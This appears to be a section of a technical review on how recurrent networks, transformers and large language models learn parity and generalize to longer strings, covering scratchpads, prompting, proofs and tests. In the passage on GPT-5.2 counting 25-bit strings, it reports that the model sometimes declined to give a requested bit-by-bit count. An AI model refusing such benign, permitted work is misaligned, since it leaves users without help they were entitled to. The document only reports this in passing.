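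A recurrent network can be perfect on parity and still be unreliable at remembering the first symbols of a string. Pert and colleagues designed tasks in which the answer depends only on the first few symbols. The simplest is to report the first symbol of a string of 0s and 1s after reading the rest. The recurrent network that was perfect on parity with every seed averaged 82.2 percent on this task, and 65.4 percent when it had to report the first two symbols, with a standard deviation of 24 points across seeds. The LSTM and the log-depth unit scored 100 percent on both. The recurrent network's results fit the conclusion of Schmidhuber and colleagues that parity on long strings is a weak benchmark for such networks.

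## Models that write out intermediate steps, and large language models

A transformer that answers immediately runs the same number of layers on every string. It can compute for longer if it writes intermediate results first, because the whole network runs again for each symbol it writes. These results are called a scratchpad, or a chain of thought when a language model writes them in ordinary language. For parity, the natural scratchpad is the running parity. Writing it gives a transformer one pass through its layers per bit, much as a recurrent network takes one step per bit.

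For the input 0101, the scratchpad is 0110. The first value copies the first bit, and each later value combines the previous value with the next bit. 0 and 1 give 1, then 1 and 0 give 1, and finally 1 and 1 give 0, which is the answer. Each step depends on at most two symbols, whereas an answer computed in one step depends on all *n* bits.

A model that writes out intermediate steps must still find the next input bit at each step. If the string comes first, followed by an equals sign and then the scratchpad, that bit is always exactly *n* places behind the last symbol written, where *n* is the length of the string. A model trained on strings of up to 20 bits has never had to attend 40 places back, so on a 40-bit string it can learn the update rule perfectly and still apply it to the wrong bit.

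### Fine-tuning and prompting in 2022

Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, made the first broad test of these ideas on pretrained models. They began by fine-tuning (further training on one task) four of Google's LaMDA language models, with 244 million, 422 million, 1 billion and 64 billion parameters. The models trained for 20,000 steps to give the parity directly from random strings of 10 to 21 bits. (The paper's appendix gives the range as 3 to 20.) They were near perfect at the training lengths, but their accuracy fell quickly on longer strings of up to 40 bits, and the largest model did little better than the smallest, despite having about 260 times as many parameters.

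Their next experiment separated the number of 1s from the length. Every string had 30 bits, with 10 to 20 ones in training and 1 to 30 in testing. Accuracy was 100 percent for the training counts and averaged about 50 percent for the others. At any single count outside the training range, accuracy was close to either 0 or 100 percent, because the models gave the same answer to every string made mostly of 0s and the same answer to every string made mostly of 1s. Answering this way gives an average accuracy of 47 or 53 percent over the 19 untrained counts. The transformers in ALTA failed in the same way two years later.

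Fine-tuning settings also mattered. Models with almost the same loss at the training lengths differed widely on longer strings, and larger learning rates gave the best results. The loss at the training lengths therefore couldn't be used to pick the model that generalized best.

Fine-tuning the models to write the running parity before the answer did not make them generalize reliably to longer strings. Anil and colleagues suspected that this was due to untrained position information at long distances and a tendency to end the output too early. They padded every input and scratchpad with dummy symbols so that the total length and the distance to the needed bit stayed the same. Accuracy improved but still fell on longer strings, where the models made mistakes even in early steps that they got right on short strings.

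A further experiment masked the symbols that the models did not need at each step. After three steps on 11011, for example, a model needs only the fourth bit and the last value it wrote. With all the other symbols masked, the models generalized perfectly to longer strings. Masking only the irrelevant input bits helped more than masking only the old scratchpad values. The models had thus learned the update rule, and their errors came from attending to the wrong symbols.

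The best results came from few-shot prompting, in which the input contains a few worked examples and the weights stay fixed. Anil and colleagues rewrote parity as a story about a coin that starts heads up. Each line names a person who flips the coin or doesn't, and the solution repeats the name and gives the coin's new state. With examples of only a few flips, a LaMDA model with 128 billion parameters wrote correct solutions of up to 20 steps. Fine-tuning it on prompts with such examples made it more accurate at both short and long lengths. Fine-tuning it without examples in the prompt made it less accurate at the longer lengths than it was without fine-tuning.

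The table gives their overall verdicts, which also cover a second task, tracking the values of variables in short programs.

| Method | Training lengths | Longer inputs | Improves with model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Near perfect | Poor | No |
| Examples in the prompt | Poor | Poor | No |
| Fine-tuning and examples | Near perfect | Poor | No |
| Fine-tuning and scratchpad | Near perfect | Poor | No |
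| Examples and scratchpad | Fair | Fair | Yes |
| All three | Near perfect | Near perfect on parity only | Yes |

Anil and colleagues concluded that models can learn some skills better from examples in the prompt than from fine-tuning, even with unlimited training data. The labels in the coin story may explain part of the difference. Each flip has a name and a number beside it, and the solution repeats both, so the model can find the right line by its content, as with the matching random words of Ebrahimi and colleagues. But the labels can't explain all of it, since fine-tuning without examples hurt accuracy at the longer lengths in the coin story too.

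The error rate per step stayed roughly constant along the solution in the fine-tuned model that had examples in its prompt. Even with a constant error rate, accuracy falls as sequences get longer. Under the formula for independent errors, a model that reaches 80 percent accuracy at 20 flips makes a wrong update at about 1.3 percent of steps and would score only 54 percent at 100 flips.

### Scratchpads that extend to longer strings

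Later designs mark the next bit the model needs, or hide everything else. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) used position coupling, which gives each bit and its scratchpad value the same position number. In the paper's example, the four bits of 0101 are numbered 2, 3, 4 and 5, the equals sign is numbered 1, and the scratchpad values 0110 are again numbered 2, 3, 4 and 5. The bit needed for the next value is therefore always numbered one higher than the last symbol written, whatever the length of the string.

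They trained a six-layer transformer from scratch on 10,000 strings and tested it on 10,000 strings at each length. Without a scratchpad, accuracy fell to 50 percent just past the training lengths with each of three ordinary ways of handling position. With a scratchpad but no coupling, two of the three ways did well up to 35 bits. With both a scratchpad and coupling, accuracy was near perfect up to 100 bits, the longest string the model could accept because its position numbers stopped at 101. During training, the numbering started at a random point so that the model learned to use all of them.

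The inductive scratchpad in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) lets the model attend only to the input and the previous step while it writes a new one. Positions are also renumbered as if no other steps existed, so each step is the same kind of problem however many steps came before it.

For parity, they scattered the bits over 60 slots and left the rest blank. With 12 slots, the string 011001 might become .01.10.0..1. with dots for blanks. Each step writes the slot number of the next bit, its value and the parity so far. Counting slots from 0, the first step records slot 1, value 0, parity 0. The next two record slot 2, value 1, parity 1 and slot 4, value 1, parity 0. Because the bits are scattered, every slot is used during training, even though no training string has more than 30 bits.

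Models trained on 1 to 30 bits did well at 50 bits, but at 55 bits the result depended on the seed. Abbe and colleagues ran ten seeds and reported the median. They also found that accuracy on long strings was sensitive to dropout and weight decay, which regularize the network during training. They suggest that too much regularization makes the model less certain of each symbol, which matters when it has to write many.

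They compared their design with earlier ones, counting a length as learned if most seeds scored above 80 percent.

| Method | Longest training strings | Longest strings learned |
|---|---|---|
| No position encoding | 8 bits | 12 bits |
| LaMDA with examples, fine-tuning and scratchpad | 8 bits | 20 bits |
| Scratchpad with a label beside each bit | 30 bits | 50 bits |
| Inductive scratchpad | 30 bits | 55 bits |

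The labels in the third row come from Zhou and colleagues, who put a letter before each bit. For 00110 the input is a0b0c1d1e0 and the scratchpad is +c−d+. The scratchpad starts at + for even, then gives the label of each 1 followed by the new sign, skipping the 0s, so the model must find the next 1 instead of the next bit. The studies used different models and test sets, so the table is only a rough comparison.

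All these designs require a designer who already knows the algorithm, because the designer chooses the steps and marks or restricts what each step should read. Duan and colleagues' sliding window also did this by limiting attention to the two relevant symbols. The network learns the update rule and how to follow the marks.

### What supervised steps do for learning

A scratchpad also makes parity easier to learn at a fixed length. Abbe and colleagues measure difficulty by the globality, which is the smallest number of symbols that give information about the answer once the total count of each symbol is known. For the parity of a subset of half the bits or fewer, the globality equals the size of the subset, but writing out the running parity reduces it to 2. In their experiments, the scratchpad let transformers learn the parity of the first half of the string for up to 200 of 400 bits, with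 some variation between the ten seeds. They used half the string because a transformer can count all the 1s without regard to position, so the parity of the whole string is less of a test.

Kim and Suzuki extended the proof that gradient methods fail on hidden subsets when the model writes no intermediate steps. They also proved that supervising those steps removes the difficulty. They arrange the *k* relevant bits as the leaves of a binary tree. Each node above the leaves holds the parity of the two nodes below it, and the top node holds the answer. With eight bits, the levels above the leaves have four nodes, then two, then one. The training loss counts the error at every node.

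Their theorem covers one pass of training on a transformer with one layer and these features:

- The number of relevant bits is a power of 2, and the inputs are uniformly random.
- The attention weights depend only on position, and all start equal.
- A fixed function turns the average of two values into their parity. With values written as +1 and −1, an average of 0 means they differ and gives −1, while an average of +1 or −1 means they agree and gives +1.
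- Training uses teacher forcing, which means that the model computes each node from the correct values of the earlier nodes instead of its own.
- The number of examples is slightly more than of order *d*², where *d* is the length of the string.

Under these conditions and for large *d*, a single gradient step with a suitable learning rate will, with very high probability, make the model's error small on every test string.

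The proof works because training has to find only two child nodes for each node. Each node is the parity of its children, so the product of the three values is +1 on every string, while the product of the node and any other pair of earlier values averages close to 0 over many examples. These averages make the gradient of order 1/*d*² for the two correct positions and smaller for the rest, so one large step moves nearly all the attention to the correct positions. Without supervised nodes, no such product of three values is available, and the gradient is almost the same for every subset.

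Without teacher forcing, errors at early nodes spoil the signal at later ones. Kim and Suzuki prove that the model can still learn in log₂ *k* training steps, or five for 32 bits, if it also processes extra random strings that show whether a level of the tree is giving useful output. The program sets the output of later levels to zero until that level's output is useful. The proof also requires the program to round every weight to a whole number after each training step.

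The experiments used 64-bit strings, with parity taken over subsets of 8, 16 and 32 bits. With 32 relevant bits, the network trained only on final answers kept its output near 0 on every string. The network trained on the steps without teacher forcing or the filter lowered its loss on the steps, but its answers never beat guessing, because the top node is uninformative until every level below it works. The two methods covered by the theorems solved the task. A score at chance can therefore come from a model that has most of the steps right. Each network has one position label for each place in a string of fixed length, so the experiments do not test generalization to longer strings.

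For the parity of all the bits, *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) proves an upper bound on a transformer's expected error after training. The bound is far lower when the transformer writes intermediate steps than when it answers in a single pass. The actual error may be well below the bound, though, so the high bound for a single pass doesn't prove that training a transformer to answer that way fails.

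### When worked solutions are rare

Ordinary text contains many answers without the steps that led to them. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, studied this with 50-bit strings. Each training sequence contained the bits, followed by either their parity alone or all 50 running parities. The team trained small transformers to predict each next symbol, and varied the share *p* of sequences that included the running parities.

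The models were tested with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next symbol. When *p* was above about one third, they learned to write out the steps and answered perfectly. When *p* was lower, they gave short answers that were right half the time, even after 12.8 million sequences.

A long answer begins with the first running parity, which is the first bit. A short answer is the parity of all 50 bits, which the model can't predict and which equals the first bit half the time. Among sequences that begin with the first bit, those that continue and those that stop there therefore occur in the ratio *p* to (1 − *p*)/2. Greedy decoding continues only if *p* is larger than (1 − *p*)/2, so the threshold is *p* = 1/3. At *p* = 0.25, 60 percent of these sequences stop after the first bit, so the model stops there too.

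The model could therefore compute parity even though it scored 50 percent. When the researchers drew each symbol at random according to its probability, the long answers were always right and the short ones were right half the time. If *p* is the fraction of long answers, accuracy was (1 + *p*)/2, which is 62.5 percent at *p* = 0.25.

Tsilivis and colleagues then switched to reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. Accuracy under greedy decoding rose from 50 to 100 percent within a few rounds, and the typical answer grew from 1 symbol to 50. If training keeps only correct answers, each round discards half of the short ones and none of the long ones, which doubles the odds of a long answer. Odds of 1 to 3 become 2 to 3 after one round, so 40 percent of answers are long, which is already above the threshold. For a simplified linear model, they prove that the number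 of rounds needed grows only like the logarithm of (1 − *p*)/*p*.

Reinforcement learning did not always help. If it started too early in training, answers became longer without becoming correct. One of the three algorithms was also unstable when sampling was very random and the reward depended only on the final answer. Reinforcement learning here chose between behaviours that the model had already learned from supervised training, and it relied on long solutions being among them. This is consistent with a conjecture by Abbe and colleagues that a scratchpad without supervision on its contents can't make hard tasks learnable. They proved a version of this for a task about cycles in graphs. Every string in the reinforcement learning experiments had 50 bits, so they don't test length generalization either.

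### Tests of current language models

Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, reported that GPT-5.2 answers 1 for the parity of 11000, although the correct answer is 0 because the string contains two 1s. Sato measures a model by its zero-error horizon, the largest problem size up to which it makes no errors. GPT-5.2 was right on all 30 strings of one to four bits and wrong on at least one five-bit string, so its horizon on parity is 4.

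A horizon of 4 does not mean that accuracy is near 50 percent. GPT-5.2 clearly did better than chance on the 30 strings of up to four bits, since guessing would get them all right about once in a billion tries. At five bits, only one error is known, so its accuracy could be as high as 31 out of 32, or 97 percent. Sato acknowledges that the horizon is an unstable measure, since a single mistake on a small problem can lower it from 100 to 9. Checking every string also takes a lot of computation as length grows, since there are about 2.1 million strings of up to 20 bits.

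The test's settings matter more than the horizon. In an online discussion that daigoba66 started about the paper, a commenter noted that Sato's request for a similar test, on balanced parentheses, set no reasoning level. The commenter quoted OpenAI's documentation, which says GPT-5.2 then uses the setting "none". When the commenter reran the request, the model gave the same wrong answer and used zero reasoning tokens (a token is a unit of text that the model reads or writes). The request also allowed only "Yes" or "No" as a reply. Sato's parity test very likely ran the same way, so it measured what GPT-5.2 can answer in one pass. Sato also reports that the version of GPT-5.2 that does reason often got the parentheses question wrong in January 2026, but gives no such result for parity.

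Telling a model to write out its steps doesn't guarantee that it will. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) ran GPT-5.2 with the reasoning setting at "none" and asked whether 25-bit strings held more 1s than 0s. Some replies only stated a total, and at least one of those totals was wrong. When a prompt asked for a bit-by-bit count, the model sometimes declined to give one. An error of one in the count usually leaves the majority unchanged, but it always reverses the parity.

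In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 49.6 percent on parity without written reasoning and 76.5 percent with it, averaged over five runs. Its reasoning averaged about 10,600 characters. A 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained on the task with reinforcement learning scored 98.3 percent with about 1,700 characters of reasoning. The researchers counted any response of more than 32,768 tokens as wrong, so some of Qwen3-8B's errors with reasoning may be unfinished answers.

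The most detailed test by length is from September 2026. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested five models of the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, all of which write out their reasoning. They used 100 parity strings at each of twelve lengths from 2 to 500 bits, and did the same for adding numbers, checking brackets and looking up an item in a list. They fitted the chance of a correct answer at size *n* with

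*p*(*n*) = *p*∞ + (*p*₀ − *p*∞) e^(−*n*/*ν*)

where *p*₀ is the accuracy at size zero, *p*∞ is the accuracy on very long inputs and *ν* is the length scale of the decline. If *p*₀ is 1 and *p*∞ is one half, this is the formula for a parity tracker that makes independent wrong flips, and the error rate per bit is about 1/(2*ν*). A length scale of 100 bits thus means about one wrong flip in 200 bits. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly models the errors that build up when a model must carry one of four values along a string.

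On all four tasks, the length scale grew with model size, but more slowly. For addition, it rose from 26 numbers in the smallest model to 364 in the largest, and doubling the parameter count multiplied it by about 1.6. The reasoning text also grew with problem length, and larger models did not clearly use fewer tokens. A model of this kind can therefore be accurate at 50 bits and close to chance at 500 even if its method doesn't break at a fixed length. With 100 strings, the standard error near 50 percent is 5 points, so 55 percent accuracy at a single length is indistinguishable from guessing. Missing answers also count as wrong, which can push *p*∞ below one half.

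These tests cover a few models, the most capable of which is the December 2025 version of GPT-5.2. They provide little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

### Other reasons for a score near chance

A language model may score near 50 percent on parity because of how it was tested. Qwen3-8B, for example, scored at chance only when it answered without written reasoning. A test report therefore needs to state the reasoning setting, any output length limit, and whether the model was told to give only the answer.

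Tokenization is another possible cause. Language models read text in tokens that may hold several characters. If a tokenizer groups digits in threes, it splits 11000 into 110 and 00, and the model must have learned how many 1s each group contains. Writing the running parity is also harder, because the model can't attend to the third bit on its own. Tokenization can't explain the failures of transformers trained from scratch by Cho and colleagues or Abbe and colleagues, where every bit was its own token. It also didn't make parity impossible for GPT-5.2, which was right on every string of up to four bits. A researcher can test for this effect by putting spaces between the bits, or by replacing them with words as in the coin story, and comparing the scores.

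A model may also prefer one answer. If it replies "odd" to 80 percent of strings whatever they contain, it is right on 80 percent of the odd strings and 20 percent of the even ones, which averages to 50 percent on random strings. Reporting accuracy separately for odd and even strings reveals the preference. The fine-tuned LaMDA models would look unbiased on this check if their two constant answers balanced out, so results also need to be sorted by the number of 1s. Changing the question from "is the count odd?" to "is the count even?" shows whether the model prefers a parity or the word "yes".

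### Running a program instead

Many language models can write a short program and run it. A program that sums the bits and takes the remainder after division by 2 is correct at any length, and it runs on an ordinary processor. Another participant in the forum discussion reported that ChatGPT, in its longest thinking mode, answered the parentheses question correctly after writing a Python program. Such a result shows that the model can recognise the task and write the code, but is not evidence that its network can compute parity.

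When a model writes out the running parity, the network computes each step and the text serves as its memory. Errors in the written steps accumulate as they do in a recurrent network's hidden state. When a model instead runs a program, the main risk is a copying error. By the pairing argument, a model that drops one bit of every long random string while copying it into the code scores 50 percent even if the program is correct.

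Sato left tools out to measure the model itself, and adds that a model with a calculator can still fail. The model may answer a short problem directly because the problem looks easy, or misuse the tool's result. A test that allows tools therefore needs to record, for each string, whether the model ran a program.
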